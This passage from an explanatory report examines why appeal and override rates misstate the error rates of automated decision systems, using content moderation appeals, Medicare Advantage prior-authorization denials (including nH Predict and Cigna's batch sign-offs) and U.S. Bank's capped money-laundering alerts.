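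Meta acknowledges that "not all errors are restored". According to its precision figures, about ten in every 100 removals worldwide were mistakes in the third quarter of 2025, while in the EU it restored 3.3 in every 100 after complaints in the first half of the year. If these rates were comparable, about two thirds of wrongly removed posts would have stayed down unless Meta found the errors itself. This is only a rough estimate because the periods and regions differ, but the precision figures come from random sampling, which can find errors that appeals missed.

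### Disputes outside the platforms

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), EU users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also take a case to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

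One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, publishes enough detail to show where such a percentage comes from. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. Its experts judged 2,907 cases on the content itself and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. They overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up.

In another 7,378 cases the platform did not provide the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting these as reversals would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. Dividing only the reversals that followed a review of the content by all decisions, including defaults, would lower the rate to 17%. The defaults don't show whether the platform's original decision was right.

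The platforms' failure to send content also changes which cases the experts see. Disputes about suspended accounts made up 44% of eligible cases, but the centre received the content for fewer than 150 of them, and overturned about 35% of those. The experts can often open the link themselves when a disputed post is still online, so posts left up made up nearly three quarters of the cases they judged, compared with 39% of eligible disputes. These posts also had the highest overturn rate. If the experts had judged each kind of dispute in proportion to its share of eligible cases, with the same overturn rate for each kind, their overall rate would have been about 49% instead of 59%.

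## Health insurance denials and the few that are appealed

A patient whose insurer refuses to cover a treatment can appeal, but may be in hospital while the insurer reconsiders. In the United States, insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans must report these appeals to the government. These are private plans within Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays a plan a fixed amount per member, so the plan keeps what it doesn't spend on care. Nearly all members need prior authorization, the insurer's approval before treatment, for some services, usually expensive ones such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility.

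### Where software enters

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on internal documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The insurers say their automated tools are allowed only to approve requests, and that a physician makes any final denial on medical grounds.

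A model that UnitedHealthcare considered in 2021 sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those it set aside for staff. The sorting depended partly on how often the insurer already denied the service and partly on how much staff time an automatic approval would save. Services that reviewers had often refused were therefore presumably more likely to go to reviewers again.

In early tests, staff handled cases faster with the model and denied more of them. Minutes of a company meeting attribute the extra denials to evidence against approval that the original review had missed. That may be right, but the minutes don't rule out the possibility that reviewers had become suspicious of any request the software had declined to approve.

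CVS wanted to send fewer "unnecessary" cases to its doctors, and a manager implied in a 2022 email that the doctors' denial rate would show whether this was working. The rate makes some sense as a measure of triage, because if doctors deny most of the cases they receive, few were sent to them unnecessarily. But a doctor who approves many requests makes the triage look bad, and the Senate Subcommittee warns that this could add to the pressure to deny.

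### One set of appeals, three rates

In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health policy research group KFF analysed data reported by the insurers. The insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, about 470,000, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those, about 380,000.

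| Overturned denials as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 470,000 | 81% |
| Denials | 4.1 million | 9% |
| Determinations | 52.8 million | 0.7% |

A critic of the insurers could accurately quote the first figure and an insurer the last, but none of the three is the share of denials that were wrong. If every appeal was decided correctly, that share is between 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, and 98%, if they were all wrong. These are worst-case bounds like those used earlier for the insurer's unreviewed claims.

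The share of denials that were wrong could be lower than 9%. KFF counts partial reversals as overturned, and notes that some first requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In those cases, the insurer's initial denial could have been correct given what it had received.

These figures also cover all determinations, made with or without AI, and don't separate the two, so the 81% overturn rate is not an error rate for AI. They don't distinguish between types of treatment either, although the government is testing more detailed reporting this year.

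Denial rates depend on which treatments need approval. KFF reports requests per member and the share denied for several insurers, and multiplying the two gives denials per member.

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

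UnitedHealth's denial rate is three times Elevance's, but members of the two insurers receive about the same number of denials. Centene's rate is almost the same as UnitedHealth's, yet its members receive nearly three times as many denials as UnitedHealth's members. UnitedHealth has cut the number of services that need approval and exempts some providers. If it mostly dropped requests that it would have approved anyway, its denial rate would rise without any more denials, just as an override rate rises when easy cases leave the review queue.

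### Who appeals

The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein explained in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) why court cases are a poor sample of all disputes. Suppose a plaintiff claims an amount *J* and puts the chance of winning at *p*, while the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at *d*. If a trial would cost the two sides a combined *C* more than a settlement, they have a reason to go to court only when

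(p − d) × J > C

With $100,000 at stake and $30,000 in extra costs from going to trial, the two sides will go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 30 percentage points. People seldom disagree that much when the evidence clearly favours one side, so clear cases settle and trials are mostly about close ones. If both sides have the same amount at stake and judge their chances equally well, plaintiffs tend to win about half of trials, even if they would have won 10% or 90% of all disputes.

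Priest and Klein wrote about disputes between two parties who can bargain. In a Medicare Advantage appeal, the patient alone decides whether to appeal, and the insurer rules on the first appeal. An overturned denial is therefore more like a settlement than a verdict, and there is no reason to expect an overturn rate near 50%. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

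In health insurance, too, people choose which disputes go forward. A patient has reason to appeal when the chance of success, multiplied by the value of the treatment, outweighs the trouble of appealing. If people mainly appeal when they have a strong case, unappealed denials are right more often than appealed ones. But if people don't appeal because they are ill, busy or unaware that they can, unappealed denials could be wrong just as often.

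Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorization for only a few services. KFF's figures for 2022 show that an overturn rate is a poor guide to how many denials are corrected.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Overturned per 100 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0 |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5 |
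| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2 |

Equipment had by far the highest overturn rate but the fewest overturned denials. The rate may be high because the few people who appealed had unusually strong cases or because the denials were worse, but the table can't show which.

A change in how many people appeal is more informative. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80%. Even if every 2019 appeal had succeeded, about 45% of the additional appeals would have had to succeed to produce the 2024 result, assuming the mix of denials was otherwise similar. This suggests many people who didn't appeal in 2019 would have won, but it is little help in estimating how many of the 88.5% of denials that nobody appealed in 2024 would have been overturned.

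An insurer can also change the overturn rate by predicting who will appeal. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal and win. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. The Senate Subcommittee suspected that the effort might target denials likely to be appealed rather than wrong denials in general, but its report does not show that the company used the idea.

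Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 300 of them wrong. Patients appeal 100, and the insurer overturns the 80 of those that were wrong. The next year, the cases are similar, but software picks out 60 of the 80 in advance and the insurer approves them. Patients now appeal 40 denials and win 20, so the overturn rate drops from 80% to 50%. Sixty patients get their treatment sooner, but the 220 patients with wrong denials who never appeal are no better off.

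### What a random sample of denials found

Checking denials at random avoids this problem. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's rules, and physicians judged whether the treatment was necessary where that was in question.

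They estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that were appealed that year, so appeals alone would have suggested a much higher rate of wrongful denials. Because the sample was small, the 13% has a margin of error of at least four percentage points, but the appeal figures leave a far wider range of possible rates.

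The review found that insurers reversed some of these wrong denials within three months, mostly after an appeal. These reversals made up 3% of all denials, but only about a quarter of the wrong ones. In the sample, every wrong denial that someone appealed was overturned, but most people who were wrongly denied didn't appeal.

The 13% could be too low because the investigators generally accepted a denial if one physician judged the treatment unnecessary, but required three physicians to agree that it was necessary. It could also be too high, because some of the denials followed insurers' own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the investigators could not tell whether Medicare allowed those criteria. Medicare has since tightened its rules on such criteria, so the figure may not apply to denials made today.

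### Nursing-facility admissions

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) reviews requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. It covers 19 insurers in June 2024. Those insurers had 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* from LeadingAge, an association of care providers.

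The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. Overturned denials were about 17% of all denials and 2% of all requests. The inspector general concludes that some patients were wrongly refused necessary care and that the unappealed denials are a cause for concern. This conclusion is suitably cautious, because the 95% overturn rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 82% of denials that weren't appealed were wrong.

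Overturn rates were much lower for other kinds of recovery care than for nursing facilities. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports from a companion review that insurers overturned 43% of appealed denials for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals. Insurers' first decisions on nursing facilities may have been worse, but insurers also rule on these appeals themselves and may be less willing to reverse a denial when more money is at stake. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* puts the average traditional Medicare payment at $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay, $24,000 for a rehabilitation stay and $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay. The overturn rate falls as the payment rises, although three types of care are too few to establish a pattern.

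One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97%. NaviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth, which overturned 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Such high overturn rates suggest that the first review and the appeal use different information or different standards.

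The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, cites these figures alongside a report by the news site STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine patients' care needs. But the inspector general compared contractors, not decisions made with and without AI. NaviHealth's higher denial rate could come from its software, its staff, its instructions or the requests it received.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

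NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. In one case described by the Senate Subcommittee, it projected 16.6 days in a nursing facility for a patient admitted in June 2019. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In their complaint, they allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict instead of its physicians to deny care. They say that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these denials, and they call this the tool's error rate. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

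UnitedHealth denies that the tool, nH Predict, makes coverage decisions. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports what a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, told Becker's. The spokesperson said that nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

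The complaint's figures would not support a 90% error rate even if both were correct. If patients appealed 0.2% of denials and won 90% of those appeals, 0.18% of denials would be reversed, and the appeals would provide almost no evidence about the rest. The inspector general also found a much higher appeal rate, with patients or providers appealing 18% of nursing-facility denials. The two rates may count different things, since the 0.2% refers to policyholders and the 18% to denials of admission, whereas much of the lawsuit concerns when coverage of a stay ends.

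UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for nursing-facility admission in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. Its denial rate for all prior authorization requests hardly changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the overall rate didn't reveal the increase. The increase alone doesn't show how much naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, contributed, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the pandemic changed admissions between those years.

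A better test would be how often staff departed from the algorithm's predictions, and why, though even that could mislead. The Senate Subcommittee cites media reports that UnitedHealthcare set performance goals for reviewers that included keeping closely to the algorithm's recommendations. If those reports are right, a low override rate could mean that staff were meeting their goals, even if they disagreed with the predictions.

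Some relevant evidence may come out in court. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth in March to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, how the company oversees the tool, and how it evaluates and pays the staff who recommend care. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The judge put off deciding whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

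The case may never establish how many denials were wrong. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and depend on whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as UnitedHealth said they would. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review. On that theory, members could have a claim even if they were never wrongly denied. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

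### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A physician can sign a denial without considering the case. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, a system used by Cigna, another large American insurer. PxDx compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna did not accept. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

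Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't stop anyone from receiving care, because the reviews take place after treatment. It also said that the system only matches codes and does not use AI. PxDx is therefore evidence about human sign-off on software's decisions, not about the accuracy of AI.

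Cigna's defence is partly convincing when a claim depends only on whether two codes match, because reading the medical file might add little. But a patient may have had a good reason for an unusual test, and a doctor who doesn't open the file can't find it. The patient then has to appeal, and ProPublica reported an estimate in a Cigna document that only 5% would.

Cigna's records could show that a doctor had approved every one of these denials. If the doctors changed none of them, the override rate would be zero, the same rate that careful doctors would produce if the software made no mistakes. Time per case helps distinguish careful review from approval without reading. A doctor can't read a file in 1.2 seconds, although a longer review doesn't guarantee that the doctor read it well.

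### Rules that send only denials to clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars the health plans it applies to from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Software can still approve requests without human review. WISeR, the Medicare trial described earlier, likewise requires a clinician to review every finding that a service should not be covered.

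Under the cost rule, denials justify more review than approvals, because a wrong denial can leave a sick person without care, while a wrong approval often costs only money. SB 1120 also requires plans to review their tools' performance periodically, but it does not say that they must check a random sample of approvals.

Suppose software receives 10,000 requests. It approves 9,000, of which 90 should have been refused, and recommends denying 1,000, of which 200 should have been approved. Clinicians review only the recommended denials and correct 160 of the 200 mistakes, an override rate of 16%. The insurer then adjusts the software to automatically approve 300 of the most doubtful requests, half of which should have been refused.

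| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests clinicians review | 1,000 | 700 |
| Overrides | 160 | 40 |
| Override rate per reviewed case | 16% | 5.7% |
| Wrong denials that stand | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong approvals that stand | 90 | 240 |

The override rate falls by almost two thirds while uncorrected errors nearly double, from 130 to 250. A legislator might still prefer the second arrangement, because 30 fewer patients are wrongly refused care. But the override rate doesn't show the additional wrongful approvals, and patients are unlikely to appeal them.

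The WISeR trial is meant to reduce wrong approvals. According to KFF, it runs in six states and covers services that Medicare considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, including skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. An unnecessary implant can also harm the patient. Medicare would have to check approvals separately to find the wrong ones.

Medicare Advantage insurers pay for the treatment they approve, so they have a financial reason to check their approvals. CVS tested a model designed to maximise approvals and counted as "mistakes" the requests that the model approved but the company thought should be denied. These mistakes were ten times as common for recovery care as for acute hospital admissions. CVS's idea of a mistake may not match Medicare's, so an independent check would need clinicians with no financial stake in the decision.

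Wrong approvals could easily outnumber the wrong denials that appeals reveal. If 1% of the 48.7 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers approved in full in 2024 should have been denied, that would be 487,000 wrong approvals, compared with about 380,000 denials overturned on appeal.

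## Bank alert limits: the U.S. Bank enforcement record

Patients can appeal denied claims, but money launderers do not report transfers that a bank missed. A bank therefore has to investigate transactions that its software did not flag to find out what the software misses. U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, did this for about five years. It stopped in 2012, when the checks were showing a problem that it did not have the staff to fix.

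### Alerts, investigators and reports

American banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. They send these suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and law enforcement agencies use them to start or extend investigations. Software monitors transactions and raises alerts, and an investigator examines each alert and either closes it or files a report. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes the usual difficulty of handling a great many alerts, a large share of which are false.

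The threshold in these systems is a level of suspicion, so raising it sends fewer cases to people. An investigator who closes an alert overrides the software's decision to raise it. The software also decides when not to raise an alert, but normally nobody reviews those decisions.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) explains how U.S. Bank's system, SearchSpace, chose its alerts. One tool, called Security Blanket, scored activity each month by how unusual it was for the customer. The other, called Queries, was a set of 22 rules for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity.

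On the vendor's recommendation, U.S. Bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. Under such a limit, if suspicious activity doubles, the cut-off score rises and some accounts drop out of the queue only because others scored higher. The bank lowered the limit from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. The reason it usually recorded was that investigators' time was better spent on the Queries, which found more suspicious activity. Dividing the work this way would have been sensible if the bank had investigated what the Queries found, but it also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts.

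Two other practices removed cases from the queue. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers (possibly including duplicates) set off wire transfer alerts, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them. Under a "90-day rule", an account that had set off a Query alert could not set off another for 90 days, even if the first had led to a report. This exempted some of the accounts the bank had most reason to suspect. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a review of just three Queries in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

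### What the bank found below its limits

Starting in 2007, the bank ran below-threshold tests on several Queries, giving investigators small samples of alerts that fell just outside the limits. The table compares the results with those of later checks by a consultant and by the bank itself.

| Check | What investigators examined | Share suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's tests, to October 2009 | 47 alerts just outside the limits | 36% |
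| Bank's tests, year to November 2011 | Samples from four Queries | 30–80%, average 50% |
| Consultant, 2014 | 68 accounts below the Query limits | 38% |
| Consultant, 2014 | 97 accounts below the Security Blanket limit | 22% |
| Look-back after a 2015 order | 24,179 alerts the bank had not reviewed | 9% |

In the bank's own tests and the look-back, "suspicious" means that the bank filed a report. In the consultant's count, it means that the consultant could not reasonably explain the account's activity. The officer in charge of the bank's anti-money-laundering work recorded the rate in the first row as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%, so the table uses 36%. With so few cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 24% to 50%.

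At an average of 50%, investigators would have found one reportable case for every two additional alerts they opened just below the limits. The insurer in the earlier example needed 31 extra reviews to correct one more error.

The same figure is weak evidence about alerts further below the limits. The samples from 2009 came from within 10% of the threshold, where suspicious cases should be most common. The look-back covered a much wider set, including customers and money transfers that the bank had not monitored properly, and only 9% of its alerts led to reports. The consultant also estimated that a Security Blanket limit of 1,000 instead of 500 from April 2006 to December 2008 would have produced 561 more reports from at most 16,500 more alerts, a rate of at least about 3%. The bank's tests were a good guide to whether it should move its limits a little, but multiplying all the alerts it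 had suppressed by 50% would have greatly overestimated the missing reports.

### Why the testing ended

For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer warned his superior that the number of reports would be 47% higher that year than in 2007 and enquiries from law enforcement 123% higher, with only 15.6% more staff. He wrote that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the test results should lead the bank to investigate more alerts. He repeated the warning in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

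Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to review more alerts, but the bank did not have the staff. In April 2012 the bank ended the tests and kept the limits. According to the committee's minutes, the reason was that most customers with suspicious activity below the limits would eventually exceed them and be reviewed anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, calls this explanation a pretext.

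That claim rested on a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers had risen above the limits, and it ignored the delay for those who did. If the claim had been true, many of the missed cases would have surfaced later, as missed cancers do between screening rounds. The company admitted that it stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding reportable activity that the bank was not dealing with.

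A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with score thresholds, but staff had chosen them to reproduce it, and the tool went on producing between 380 and 610 alerts a month. The thresholds looked like the risk-based system that regulators wanted, so an examiner who asked only whether the bank used a threshold or a cap would have missed that they reproduced the old limit. The bank kept the caps on the Queries until 2014.

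Senior staff also hid the caps from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main supervisor, which had warned against basing the amount of monitoring on staff numbers. In 2013, colleagues prepared slides to warn the chief executive about the caps, but the executive who oversaw compliance removed the references to them. The practice came to light in 2014, after a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank began asking about its alerts.

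### Late reports and penalties

The OCC's 2015 order made the bank re-examine old transactions, which led it to file 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of suspicious activity. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, covering over $318 million, to suppressed alerts. Of these, 987 came from six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014. The other 541 came from September 2015 to February 2016, after the bank had lifted the caps, so some may have had another cause. The bank probably failed to file many more reports, because the caps lasted at least five years and it re-examined only parts of that time. Many of the reported transactions may have been innocent, however, since a report records only a suspicion.

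The penalties overlap. The $528 million that the parent company agreed to pay to settle criminal charges included a $75 million fine from the OCC, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but accepted $70 million because the criminal settlement covered the rest. The total across all agencies was $613 million, according to MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018). The penalties also covered other failures, including thousands of inaccurate reports on cash transactions and the bank's handling of a customer who ran an illegal lending business.

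FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate.

### What the bank's override rates could show

Investigators sampled transactions that the software had not escalated, and each one that led to a report counts as a reversal of the software's decision. In the year to November 2011, they reversed about half of the decisions they sampled. After April 2012 they no longer saw these decisions, so reversals fell to zero even though the software and its limits stayed the same.

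The caps could also have lowered the override rate among the alerts that investigators reviewed. Suppose investigators file reports on 45% of the 500 most suspicious alerts each month and 35% of the next 500. With a limit of 1,000 alerts, they override the software on 60% of them by closing them without a report. Lowering the limit to 500 cuts the override rate to 55%, so the software seems more accurate, although the bank files 175 fewer reports a month. Geoffrey Berman, the US Attorney who brought the case, said the bank imposed its caps "to create the appearance that the program was operating properly".

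The U.S. Bank case is only partly comparable to AI triage. The Queries were rules written in advance, and some of the people who set the caps knew what the caps kept from review. A model that decides when to escalate could produce the same gap without anyone choosing it, so there would be no memo recording the decision.

One enforcement case is also not enough to tell how common the practice is. FinCEN had already taken public action against other banks for capping alerts. But regulators investigate banks when they have a reason to, so enforcement cases, like appeals, are a selected sample.

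### Can a backlog justify a higher threshold?

FinCEN says it had told banks before this case that it considered capping alerts based on staff numbers reckless. Yet in Wang and Rachev's backlog model, described earlier, the best policy sends people fewer cases as their queue grows, so a bank that followed it would be adjusting its alerts to its staff's capacity.

The model treats the number of reviewers as fixed and is used to decide how to spend their time, while regulators expect a bank to hire enough investigators for the risks it takes on. A short surge in alerts might justify a temporary change, since training investigators takes time, but U.S. Bank's shortage lasted for years. What the model calls the price of adding a case to the queue had stayed high for so long that hiring was the obvious response.

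A threshold based only on the bank's own costs would also have been too high, because most of the harm from a missed report fell on crime victims and the police. The law requires a bank to report what it has reason to suspect, even when the department is busy.

Removing the caps without hiring anyone would not have worked. If all 24,179 look-back alerts had arrived in a single six-month period, each of the bank's 32 investigators would have had about 125 more alerts to investigate each month, or six more every working day. Many alerts might have waited past the reporting deadline, normally 30 days after a bank detects suspicious activity. After 2015 the bank spent more than $200 million on the programme, and by the time of the settlement 228 of its staff investigated alerts as part of their jobs.

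A bank could reconcile the two positions by treating a higher threshold as a decision it has to defend. It would record why it raised the threshold and for how long, and keep sampling to estimate how many reports it was missing and tell when that number had become too large. This fits the standard in the Statement of Facts that management should test alert thresholds and document why they suit the bank's risks. U.S. Bank had a rough estimate of its missed reports for years but did not act on it, and then recorded a false reason for no longer collecting it. A bank that did all this could still break the law if it knowingly left suspicious transactions unreported.

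### AI that closes alerts

Banks now use AI to research alerts. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents have halved the time this takes (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). If investigators still make the decisions, faster research is an alternative to capping the number of alerts, because the same staff can work through more of them.

Closing alerts without an investigator is a larger step, and there are few public figures on how often banks do it. KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* states that AI agents eliminate 80% to 90% of false alerts in sanctions screening, which compares customers and payments with lists of sanctioned people and organisations. KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on such systems, also says that regulators won't accept AI as the final decision-maker on a case. These claims are hard to reconcile. If a person properly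 checks every alert that an agent marks for closure, the agent saves less work than the figure suggests, but the agent is in effect making the decision if a person only signs off the closures in bulk, as Cigna's doctors did with denials.

A count of eliminated false alerts is also accurate only if the alerts were false. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, 100 of them real, and an agent closes 85% of the false ones.

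| | Agent closes 5 real alerts | Agent closes 50 real alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts left for investigators | 1,580 | 1,535 |
| Real alerts among them | 95 | 50 |
| Share real, up from 1% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Real alerts per 1,000 closed | 0.6 | 5.9 |

Investigators would see the share of real alerts more than triple even if the agent had closed half of the real ones. A random sample of 1,000 closed alerts would probably be large enough to distinguish the two agents, but a sample the size of the consultant's at U.S. Bank would not.

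The bank would need to sample differently from U.S. Bank, which looked just below its limits to decide whether to move them. An agent that misreads a name or a document may be confident but wrong, so its mistakes may not be near any threshold. The people who check its closures should also reach their own view before they see the agent's reasoning, since a wrong AI answer can mislead them.

A rising confirmation rate can still reflect better detection. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that a bank uses to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The share of alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to over 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. Raising the threshold alone would have produced fewer alerts, so the system probably got better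 at finding mules, unless mules had become more common. Some of the gain could come from the AI-written explanation that accompanies an alert, which may persuade analysts as well as inform them.

Analysts can also watch a doubtful account for a few weeks, which gives the bank a later check on alerts they were unsure about. They say that flagged accounts often show clear signs of misuse in that time. Neither that check nor the 89% covers mules that the system never flagged.

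### What supervisors require

In April 2026 the OCC and two other regulators replaced the main American guidance on testing bank models, which dated from 2011. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers AI models unless they are generative or agentic. It therefore covers older kinds of scoring software but not an agent that reads an alert and closes it. At the same time, the OCC withdrew a 2021 statement on how to apply the old guidance to anti-money-laundering systems.

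Even where the new guidance applies, it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, according to OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that they can still criticise a bank when poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also plan to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

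The law under which FinCEN penalised U.S. Bank still applies, whatever technology a bank uses, and requires internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. U.S. Bank also failed on independent testing. The OCC had recommended an independent check of SearchSpace, but the employee who ran the system wrote his own assessment and had a colleague sign it. He told the colleague that outside auditors would cost "tens of thousands" and that he would do "until we are forced to go there". The four requirements don't specify below-threshold testing, so a bank could commission independent testing that left out the alerts its AI had closed.

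Regulators are also proposing to give banks credit for using AI. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* describes an April 2026 proposal that would take effect a year after FinCEN makes it final. The proposal encourages banks to use AI in ways that produce "demonstrable outputs" showing that their programmes are effective. Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* adds that regulators would count such use in a bank's favour when considering penalties. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. These would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

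Caps that lasted five years would presumably still count as systemic. It is less clear what evidence regulators will accept that an AI system is effective. A bank could cite a fall in false alerts or a high confirmation rate, but U.S. Bank's caps could have improved both. Reports that investigators filed after reopening a random sample of closed alerts would be better evidence, though a bank that published them would also be documenting its own mistakes.
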